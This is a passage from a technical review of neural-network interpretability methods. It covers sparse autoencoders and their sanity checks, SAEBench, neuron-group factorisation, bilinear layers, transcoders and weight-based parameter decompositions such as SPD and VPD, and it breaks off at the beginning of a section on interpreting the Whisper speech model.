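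Language models differ from this network in ways that favour SAEs. GPT-2 processes a very wide range of text, and most of its variables are irrelevant to any given token. An animal's height, the mood of a Latin verb and the syntax of a computer program rarely matter at once. The variables for one task could therefore all be active together and still be inactive on most tokens, as an SAE requires.

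Limited dictionary size also makes an SAE less likely to give combinations of variables their own latents. If a model had 500 tasks with fifty variables each, 25,000 latents would cover all the variables, and one of Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries is about that size. Covering 1,000 combinations per task would take half a million latents. But this limit weakens as dictionaries grow. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, would have ample room for these combinations, and Leask and colleagues' results suggest that large dictionaries do contain many of them. One response is parameter decomposition, which looks for simple parts in a network's weights instead of its activations.

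### SAEs on random transformers

If structure in the text is enough to produce plausible latents, an SAE should find some even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three versions that had random weights:

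- The first version replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance.
- The second did the same but kept the trained matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions.
- The third was the model as it stood at the start of training.

As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

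The team trained TopK SAEs on all of these, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active at a time. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with highlighted tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers, while those for the control were close to chance. The trained and random models were also much closer to each other than to the control in explained variance and in the similarity between activations and reconstructions. Training affected the fuzzing scores more in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

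This may be partly because random weights preserve sparse structure already in the text. If an input is a sum of a few sparse features, x = Dz, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions of the features but not the features z themselves. In toy experiments, random two-layer networks also made their outputs easier to describe sparsely, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues left open which effect matters more in transformers.

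The latents from trained and random networks differed in sophistication, though. In random models, a latent's strongest activations tended to fall on one or very few tokens, while in trained models they spread over more tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues conclude that high interpretability scores alone cannot show that an SAE has found learned computation. They explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much better structure from a trained transformer than from a random one.

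### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They first ran a planted-feature test like Conjecture's, but with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. (A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries of different sizes, each of which has to reconstruct the activation.) Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The right design can succeed under favourable conditions, since the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally common.

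They then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some of them, either the decoder or the encoder kept its random starting weights throughout training. A few of the results, from SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more, were:

| Test | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single latent as a classifier (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
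| RAVEL score for targeted edits (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The RAVEL test changes one fact about a subject while trying to leave the others unchanged. An ideal edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

The classification result is the most damaging for SAEs. With so many latents to choose from, a random direction will often separate, say, sports news from business news by chance. On the other two tests, full training gave a clear advantage.

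The paper's headline claim that random baselines match trained SAEs rests largely on a third, milder baseline, which let decoder directions move during training as long as their cosine similarity with their starting points stayed at 0.8 or higher. This baseline came close to full training on explained variance (0.79) and interpretability (0.88, compared with 0.90), and sometimes beat it on RAVEL. But random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to almost any feature, so a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a similarity of about √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with that feature, which leaves the latent room to learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

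### SAEBench and simple probes

The standard collection of tests is SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released in December 2024. It includes the classification and RAVEL tests above, and automatic interpretation. Its spurious correlation removal test starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers ablate the latents most associated with gender. Its targeted probe perturbation test checks whether ablating the latents for one profession damages the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for others.

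Chanin audited SAEBench in May 2026 and recommended dropping both of these ablation tests. With 500 latents ablated, scores on both fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. He also built a perfect dictionary from the true features of synthetic data. With the usual ten latents ablated, it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal.

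The classification tests did better. The rank correlation between their scores and the true recovery of features ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. This is some of the most encouraging recent evidence for SAE research, because it means a practical test can track whether an SAE has found the right directions, at least on synthetic data. But the scores level off too early. With 16 latents, classifiers for single features were over 99 per cent accurate for almost every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Small differences in score between SAEs can also be noise. For the original version of the test with a single latent, Chanin calculates that the scores of two SAEs must differ by about 0.035 for one run of each to tell them apart.

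SAEs have done poorly when compared with simpler tools on practical tasks. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, which compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression on the activations. The SAE classifiers did worse when training examples were scarce, when labels contained errors and when the test data differed from the training data. One might have hoped that a few meaningful latents would help in these conditions. In the first-letter experiments, none of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched a linear probe either.

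Wu, Arora and colleagues found in 2025 that SAE latents were also worse at steering models than prompting or a difference-of-means direction, which is the average activation on inputs with a concept minus the average on inputs without it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related classification task the same year and announced that it was making SAE research a lower priority. It still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

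These results are more direct evidence about how useful latents are than about whether they are the model's own features. A probe can work well by using a correlation that the model ignores, and an SAE can contain the right feature but represent it too imprecisely to match the probe. Probes also need labelled examples of a concept the researcher already has in mind, while an SAE can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for.

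### Groups of neurons

SAEs now have competition in unsupervised discovery as well. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF) on the neurons inside an MLP layer. They put the neurons' activations on many tokens into a matrix A, with one column per token, and approximate it as

A ≈ ZY

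Each column of Z describes a feature as a group of neurons, with most entries set to zero. There is no separate encoder to train. Y, which cannot contain negative numbers, gives the strength of each feature on each token and so records which tokens each feature came from.

In the steering test, they amplified features while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B continued the phrase "I think that". GPT-4o mini then rated how strongly the text expressed the intended concept and how fluent it was. SNMF features scored higher than SAE latents in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions made by subtracting averages. SNMF and the public SAEs were about equally good at detecting concepts in new text.

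The comparison is not quite even, because 100 SNMF features may be broader and easier to steer with than 100 latents drawn at random from a very large dictionary. Shafran and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs with the same number of features on the same data. These also did worse than SNMF, although such a small dataset may not suit an SAE. They tested SNMF with fewer than 500 features, so it is unclear whether it would work with as many features as modern dictionaries have.

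SNMF also describes patterns in activations, so the giraffe argument applies to it. But its features consist of the model's own neurons, which makes them easier to test. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying a group of neurons shared by all the weekday features raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit and lowered most of the others. The model seems to build each day from a general weekday part and a part specific to that day, a structure that neither seven independent latents nor a single "weekday" latent would show.

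### Using an imperfect dictionary

The pragmatic defence of SAEs is that a dictionary can be useful without being canonical. Conmy and Nanda did not need a complete list of GPT-2 XL's features to find a direction that made its text angrier, and the study of GPT-2 small's bracket latents needed only a few latents that passed a causal test. Researchers can use an SAE to suggest hypotheses and discard the ones that fail testing.

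This defence works for claims that something is present in a model, but it helps little with claims that something is absent. A model may be deceiving someone even when no latent for deception is active, because the dictionary may lack the feature, a narrower latent may have absorbed it, or it may lie in the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. Larger dictionaries reduce the risk of a missing feature but tend to increase the risk of absorption.

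It also means choosing a dictionary to suit the task instead of looking for the correct one. A small dictionary might be better for finding a general property such as colour, and a large one for finding a specific person. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes on each task, since they cannot use their methods to predict which will work best.

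## Explaining the computation between features

An SAE describes one activation. With one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, a researcher can see that latents for "not" and for negative words were active before the layer and that a latent for positive words was active after it, but not how the layer computed the output latent from the input latents. This is hard to work out because each neuron applies a nonlinearity to a weighted sum of many features, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are present. Studies of circuits between SAE latents often use gradients, which measure the effect of a small change for one input and may not hold for another.

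Researchers have tried to address this problem by designing layers without the nonlinearity, by training a sparse substitute for the layer, and by decomposing the weights instead of the activations.

### Layers that are quadratic in their input

Many recent language models have gated MLP layers. These multiply the input by two matrices, W and V, apply a nonlinearity to one of the results, and multiply the two results entry by entry. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinearity:

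g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Here ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and a third matrix P maps g(x) to the layer's output. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues worked out how to analyse such a layer from its weights alone.

Neuron a multiplies two numbers, one from row wₐ of W and one from row vₐ of V:

g(x)ₐ = (wₐ · x)(vₐ · x) = xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x

Multiplying this out gives one term for each pair of input entries. Now take any output direction u, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5. The output along u is a weighted sum of the neurons, so it has the same form:

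u · Pg(x) = xᵀQx  Q = Σₐ (Pᵀu)ₐ wₐvₐᵀ

The entry of Q in row i and column j is the weight on the product of inputs i and j. The order of the two inputs makes no difference to their product, so one can replace the entries for (i, j) and (j, i) with their average. This makes Q symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors qᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ. Therefore

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (qᵢ · x)²

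This is exact for every possible input. It also removes the interactions, because each eigenvector now makes its own contribution to the output.

The simplest example is a layer that multiplies two inputs. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½, which gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the two terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. If both inputs are 1, the terms are 1 and 0, which sum to 1. A pair of eigenvectors with opposite signs can therefore act as an AND gate.

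Pearce and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with one bilinear layer and used each digit's logit as the output direction. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues match shapes that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. A network therefore does not need convolution to learn parts of digits. Other eigenvectors resemble whole digits, the only features Anthropic had found in its ReLU classifiers, although the two studies differ in architecture and method.

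A handful of eigenvectors per digit kept accuracy within about 0.01 per cent of the full network's. The top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Networks trained without added noise had eigenvectors with weight on stray pixels near the edge of the image, where fewer than 1 per cent of digits have any ink. The team used these eigenvectors to design a mask over those pixels without running the network, and the mask made the network misclassify digits.

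The same method solved a version of the challenge that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had worked out by hand. The secret rule was whether an image resembled either a particular image of a 1 or its photographic negative. A squared dot product with the target image is large in both cases, so a single eigenvector can compute the rule, and the bilinear network had an eigenvector that matched the target. This test was easier than the original because the team trained its own network for it, and the method does not work on the challenge's convolutional network.

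### The "not" circuit

For text, the team used a six-layer bilinear transformer with about 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. The team trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers. For a chosen output latent, multiplying Q on both sides by the input latents' decoder directions gives one number for each pair of input latents, which measures how strongly that pair drives the output latent.

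One output latent in layer 4 activates on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes "good", "safe" and "nice". Another promotes "bad", "hurt" and "sad", and points in almost exactly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.975). The largest interactions for the first latent pair a negation latent with a latent that promotes negative words, and neither kind has much effect by itself. In a sad passage, for instance, the word "not" would shift the model's prediction towards "happy".

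This is the AND gate again, with two eigenvalues that stand out, at 0.62 and −0.66. Their eigenvectors alone predict the latent's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where it is active. Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit because it was clear, but they also measured how well the approximation works for other latents. Across three bilinear language models, the largest with 335 million parameters, most output latents had a correlation above 0.75 with their two-eigenvector approximation on tokens where the latent was active.

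The mean correlation depends heavily on how long the SAE trains. With 16 times as much training, it rose from 0.17 to 0.59 for one set of SAEs, while the normalised error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The usual measures would have differed little between an SAE whose latents have simple causes in the weights and one whose latents do not.

None of this applies to GPT-2 as it stands, because its neurons use the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and so no matrix of pairwise weights reproduces a layer exactly. Belrose and Rigg's quadratic formula for an MNIST network was an approximation for the same reason. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear transformers reached the same loss as gated ones in the same training time, though they needed about 6 per cent more data. They also converted TinyLlama, a gated model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually flattening its nonlinearity during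 400 million tokens of further training, which raised its loss by about 0.05. GPT-2's layers have no gate matrix, so this conversion would require adding one.

Analyzing a bilinear layer also explains only one step of the computation. Two bilinear layers in a row compute a polynomial of degree four, and the team relied on SAEs to supply meaningful directions between layers. A bilinear layer's eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, but features in superposition are not, so one eigenvector can still mix several features.

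### A sparse substitute for each MLP layer

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input x. It can be trained for an ordinary network without changing the network.

Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the prediction, while keeping few latents active. Each latent then describes a step of computation. Its encoder direction eⱼ determines when it is active, and it adds its decoder direction dⱼ to the residual stream.

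Because the stream is a sum, connections between transcoders in different layers are easy to calculate. If latent i in an early layer has activation fᵢ, its direct contribution to the input of latent j in a later layer is

fᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

apart from a rescaling step before each layer. The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so a researcher can list the latents that could activate latent j without running any text. On a particular prompt, fᵢ shows which of them actually did.

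A network may build up one feature over several layers, and separate transcoders for each layer would then represent it as a chain of near-duplicate latents. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the chain as one latent, which reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used CLTs to draw attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Each graph's nodes are the tokens of one prompt, the active latents and the possible next tokens, and its edges are direct effects like the one above. Extra nodes represent the part of each MLP output that the CLT does not reproduce.

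The CLT replaces the MLP layers but not the attention blocks, and the graphs keep each head's attention pattern fixed as it was on the prompt. If a model completes "The princess lost" with "her", a graph could show that a latent for femaleness at "princess" promotes "her" two words later, but not why an attention head moved information from that position. Kamath and colleagues later extended the graphs to attention. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), that extension still does not identify computations spread over several heads.

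Braun and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, also question how faithfully a transcoder reproduces the computation of the layer it replaces. A transcoder is much wider than that layer and often uses a different nonlinearity, so it can match the layer's outputs through a computation the layer could not perform. A close match on familiar text therefore doesn't guarantee a match on unfamiliar text. Engineers also can't tell from it which of the model's own weights to change.

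### Splitting weights into rank-one parts

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of components, with the aim that only a few of them matter on any one input. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in early 2025. Each of its components had as many parameters as the whole network. On each input, APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered most, ran the network with only the top k, and trained them to reproduce the original output.

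*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with this method. Splitting GPT-2 small into 10,000 components would take as much memory as 10,000 copies of the model. The results also depended on choosing k correctly, which is hard without knowing how many mechanisms an input uses. Finally, gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

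Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

A subcomponent takes the dot product of the input with a vector v_c and outputs another vector, u_c, multiplied by the result. For a 768 × 3,072 MLP matrix in GPT-2, describing one subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. Subcomponents that work together can be grouped into larger components afterwards.

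The earlier example with three features in two dimensions shows what a good decomposition looks like. The matrix that stores the features has the directions A, B and C as its columns, so it is the sum of three rank-one matrices, each with one nonzero column. If only the first feature is present, the other two matrices multiply zeros, and removing them doesn't change the output. A singular value decomposition would split this 2 × 3 matrix into at most two parts, too few to separate the features. SPD allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

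SPD gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input, which a small auxiliary network predicts. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay on, and 0 means that removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss penalises any change in the network's output, any difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights, and high importance values. The last penalty pushes the auxiliary network to mark as many subcomponents as it can as removable.

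The masks are random because removing everything unimportant at once is too weak a test. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both might seem unimportant, but removing either alone changes the logit by 5. Random masks expose such pairs and also discourage splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies, because copies marked as unimportant would often be partly on and distort the output.

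### Known mechanisms in toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues first applied SPD to Elhage and colleagues' network with five features in two dimensions. Of the 20 subcomponents they allowed, five matched the network's five columns and the other 15 shrank to almost zero. The lengths of the five matching subcomponents were within 1 per cent of the true ones on average, whereas APD's were about 10 per cent too short, similar to the shrinkage in SAEs.

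They then inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the network. A transcoder on this step could keep adding increasingly specialised latents. SPD split the matrix into two subcomponents, the fewest that can add up to it, and again found the five feature columns. APD failed on this network.

A harder case was a network with 50 neurons that learns to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). SPD split the neurons' input weight matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, each spread over several neurons. In the output weight matrix, it found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always active together, which suggests a single large mechanism. APD had split the output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function.

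Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD is right and that APD used a bad value of k, but they were unsure of the correct answer beforehand. When they made SPD's penalty on importance too large, SPD also split the second matrix into roughly one part per function. The importance values and the reconstruction got worse at that setting, which is a warning sign that the penalty is too large. Still, the choice of penalty affected how many mechanisms they found, even in a network of 50 neurons.

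### Two facts in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. In text, a subcomponent can matter for one occurrence of a word but not another, so they gave the auxiliary network a small attention layer.

One test of SPD used a two-layer attention-only transformer that had learned to find an earlier occurrence of a special token and repeat the token after it. The first layer has to mark the token that follows the special one, and the second has to copy that token to the end of the sequence. SPD found one subcomponent in each matrix except the second layer's value matrix, where it found 11, probably because this matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposed model gave almost exactly the same answers as the original. Its first-layer attention differed noticeably, perhaps at positions that don't affect the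 answer, since training used only the last position.

They then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 subcomponents were active. In the MLP of layer 0, two were specific to "obe" and "Bryant" and one to "Woods". Suppressing one athlete's directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence. After the edit, GPT-2 still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with Tiger Woods, so the edit affected only the link from athlete to sport.

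With two sentences, though, SPD only has to distinguish Bryant from Woods, so a subcomponent for "Woods" could concern the golfer, the surname or anything else that sets the sentences apart. Christensen and Smith also note that when a decomposition covers little of what a model does, training can use the spare subcomponents to build a new, smaller circuit. They reduced this risk by replacing only a random selection of the decomposed layers at a time.

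### Ablations chosen by an adversary

Random masks miss rare but damaging combinations of subcomponents. For example, if half of 1,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents each add 0.01 to a logit and the other half each subtract 0.01, the errors from random masks mostly cancel and typically total about 0.09. An adversarial mask that keeps every positive subcomponent and removes every negative one shifts the logit by 5.

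Braun and colleagues included such an adversary in their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). During training, it uses gradient ascent to find the masks that change the output most, within the limits set by the importance values. VPD also has a penalty that increases slightly more than proportionally with how often a subcomponent is important. This discourages merging mechanisms that write to the same direction on different inputs. The sum of such mechanisms has rank one, so SPD, without this penalty, could leave them merged.

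They applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on part of a public text collection called the Pile. It has the same width as GPT-2 small. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, but only about 10,000 were ever important. On an average token, 205 were. The model's loss depends on what happens to the rest:

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent pretraining compute |
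|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Braun and colleagues compare these figures with the 10 per cent that Gao and colleagues reported for an SAE on GPT-4. VPD replaces the whole model except its token matrices, while the SAE replaced one activation. But this measure penalises better models such as GPT-4 more heavily, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method loses less.

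Adversarial tests show that the importance values are not yet reliable. The adversary can only change subcomponents that VPD has marked as unimportant. After it had searched for harmful masks for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. The divergence reached 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, when the model's predictions were useless, so some combinations of these subcomponents clearly matter. Complete robustness may not be the right goal, though, because an adversary can add up tiny interference between features that has no role in the computation. Braun and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough.

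### VPD against transcoders

The team replaced all four MLP layers together, either with VPD subcomponents or with transcoders. VPD raised the loss less at a given sparsity, whether the team measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per MLP output or total active parameters. This test favours VPD because it learns to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders usually learn to match each layer's output. When the team trained and tested both methods on the same range of objectives, VPD was no longer better in every case, but it generalised better to objectives it had not been trained on.

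A language model judged how interpretable the units were by picking the odd one out from a set of text examples. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents when importance values below 0.1 were ignored. The subcomponents also did better than the latents of transcoders trained on the final output.

VPD and transcoders differed most clearly when given more capacity. The team ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, and the number in use stayed about the same. Larger transcoders used more latents, many of them narrower versions of existing ones. This is good evidence that the number of parts VPD finds depends on the model and VPD's penalties, not on how many subcomponents are available. It doesn't show whether they are the right parts, and so far the evidence comes from toy networks and small language models.

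### Attention across several heads

VPD decomposes attention in the same way as MLP layers. An attention score compares a query, computed at the current position t, with a key from an earlier position s. If the query matrix is a sum of subcomponents u_c v_cᵀ and the key matrix a sum of u′_k v′_kᵀ, the score becomes

Σ_c Σ_k (v_c · x_t)(u_c · u′_k)(v′_k · x_s)

This is another bilinear form, so it separates exactly into pairs of subcomponents, even though nobody designed the model to allow this. Each pair requires a particular feature at the current position and another at the earlier position. In this model, the middle factor also depends on the distance between the positions.

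Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model's second attention layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent produce this behaviour across several heads. Both are important on more than 96 per cent of tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others had little effect. Studying one head at a time would have shown only part of this mechanism.

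Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". It works with one key subcomponent for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it". It also responds to the verb in "she is", but is usually unimportant there because neither key is present. The detector is crude, since a verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

### Six subcomponents or 150

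The team also traced whole predictions, such as the 0.586 probability the model gives "her" after "The princess lost". They first searched, without an adversary, for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction, and found that six were enough. Four carry femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through the last attention layer, and the other two respond to the verb and promote pronouns.

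Running only these six subcomponents raised the probability of "her" to 0.895, suspiciously far above the real model's. When an adversary could partly switch the other subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six produce "her" but do not counteract the parts of the model that favour other words. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, but the adversary could still reduce the probability to 0.443.

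A second example shows how the simpler test can mislead. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant outputs of the second attention layer from the real model reduces this to 0.015. Removing them when only the selected subcomponents are running leaves the probability at almost 1, which would suggest that the layer isn't needed.

Braun and colleagues expect the same problem in much other work that finds circuits by keeping only the parts that seem to matter. A short path, like the bracket path in GPT-2 small, can be a real part of a computation without explaining all of it. VPD's own graphs are incomplete in another way. Their edges are gradients, which show how strongly one subcomponent affected another on a prompt, but not the function that connects them.

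### Editing an emoticon by hand

Subcomponents are part of the model's weights, so a researcher can edit them directly. The team chose one in the third MLP layer that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, and it mostly didn't affect colons in other contexts.

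They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small low-rank addition to its weights. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The team says it chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them. The experiment confirms what this subcomponent does, but it gives little reason yet to edit models this way when training examples are available.

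### Larger models

VPD's adversary and importance network add computation to training, and the importance network takes in activations from every layer. Whisper small has 24 layers across its encoder and decoder, compared with this model's four. The method isn't specific to text, and Braun and colleagues name vision, multi-modal and biological models as future targets.

One way to save compute is to decompose only what a model does on a chosen kind of data. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) alternates training batches of target data with batches of other data. It keeps the rest of each weight matrix as one additional part and doubles the penalty on importance for the other data, so that the subcomponents stay specific to the target data.

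*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) instead combines parameter decomposition with an SAE. Its method, ASPD, pairs each rank-one component with one SAE latent and turns the component on only when that latent is active. The components learn to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix, so the training signal does not have to pass through the rest of the model.

In this sense, a transcoder is also a parameter decomposition. Ignoring biases, a latent with encoder direction v and decoder direction u contributes u · ReLU(v · x). This equals the rank-one matrix uvᵀ applied to x when v · x is positive, and zero otherwise. ASPD differs in that the condition for switching a component on can be separate from the direction it reads.

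Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one weight matrix in each of three models, with 32 components active on an average token. A language model had to pick the odd one out of five text examples, so guessing would score 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with ASPD's local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

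They also removed the components most closely tied to a chosen feature and measured how much that feature changed relative to others. In Qwen, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as selective as removing random components, compared with 2.5 times for a transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD. In Gemma, the transcoder did better than ASPD.

These results suggest that VPD does not yet scale to models of this size, but they come from the developers of a rival method, who applied VPD to single matrices rather than a whole model. The tests also don't check whether unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, which is VPD's main aim. Cao and colleagues dropped the losses that enforce this, along with the loss that makes the parts add up to the original weights, because these losses gave mixed or worse results. ASPD therefore loses much of VPD's protection against splitting. The doubts about SAE latents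 also apply to ASPD, because an SAE determines when each component is on.

ASPD has nonetheless decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. The team used these to study how GPT-2 handles sentences like the earlier one about Alice and Bob, where it has to predict the name that appears only once. Earlier work had identified heads that detect the repeated name and others that steer attention away from it. The team found components for both functions and traced connections between them. Removing one query component and one key component from the weights of a head in layer 8 largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name. Some components were still broader than the task required. For example, one covered any token that follows a name, but the circuit needs the token after one particular name.

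## Features in Whisper

Research on Whisper has mostly used the older tools: analysis of individual neurons, SAEs on activations, and linear probes. Whisper has a residual stream and MLP layers like GPT-2's, so the SAE equations apply unchanged. The main difference is that Whisper's input is audio, which has no vocabulary and which people can't skim as they can text.

### From sound wave to transcript

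A recording is a waveform, which measures air pressure over time. Whisper uses 16,000 measurements per second of audio, so its 30-second window holds 480,000. Whisper pads shorter recordings with silence.

The first step has no learned parameters. Every 10 milliseconds, Whisper takes a 25-millisecond slice of sound and measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands (128 in large-v3, the largest version). The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by using narrow bands for low pitches and wide ones for high pitches. Taking the logarithm of each energy gives the log-mel spectrogram, a grid of 3,000 columns and 80 rows. A vowel looks like a stack of horizontal stripes, and an "s" looks like a smudge across the high bands.

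Two convolutional layers then slide small learned filters that each cover three neighbouring columns along the grid. The second layer moves two columns per step, which halves the 3,000 columns to 1,500 positions. Each position represents 20 milliseconds but draws on five spectrogram columns, or about 65 milliseconds of sound. The encoder receives one vector per position.

*Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) sums up the rest of the chain in two formulas. If A is the spectrogram and E the encoder, then

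h = E(A)  pᵢ = P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, h, c)

Here h is the encoder's output, pᵢ gives the decoder's probabilities for the next token yᵢ, and c is a short prompt of special tokens. These tokens specify, for example, the spoken language and whether to transcribe or translate.

In GPT-2, the word "can" enters the model as the same token vector every time. Two people never say "can" in exactly the same way, and neither does one person twice. Bricken and colleagues could test their Arabic latent against a list of Unicode characters, but no such list exists for the sound "b". Researchers instead use a forced aligner, a program that takes a recording and its transcript and estimates where each phoneme starts and ends. (A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words, such as the "b" in "bat".)

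A phoneme often lasts 60 to 100 milliseconds, or three to five positions, so a latent for "m" should stay active for several positions in a row. Neighbouring activations are often nearly identical, so a million Whisper activations contain far fewer independent examples than a million GPT-2 tokens.

Because the encoder's attention runs in both directions, a latent may also be responding to a later sound. An encoder latent affects the words only through the decoder's attention, so it makes little sense to multiply its direction by the output matrix, as researchers do with GPT-2. The remaining methods are to listen to the clips that activate the latent, compare its activations with labels, and change it to see what happens to the transcript.

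### Making neurons audible

Ellena Reid published an early attempt to interpret Whisper, *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023), on the LessWrong forum under the name EllenaR. She studied Whisper tiny, which has 39 million parameters and four encoder layers. For each neuron in the third layer's MLP, she searched 10,000 two-second clips for those that activated it most. A two-second clip contains many sounds, so she raised the volume around the moment when the neuron peaked, which made the phoneme that activated it stand out.

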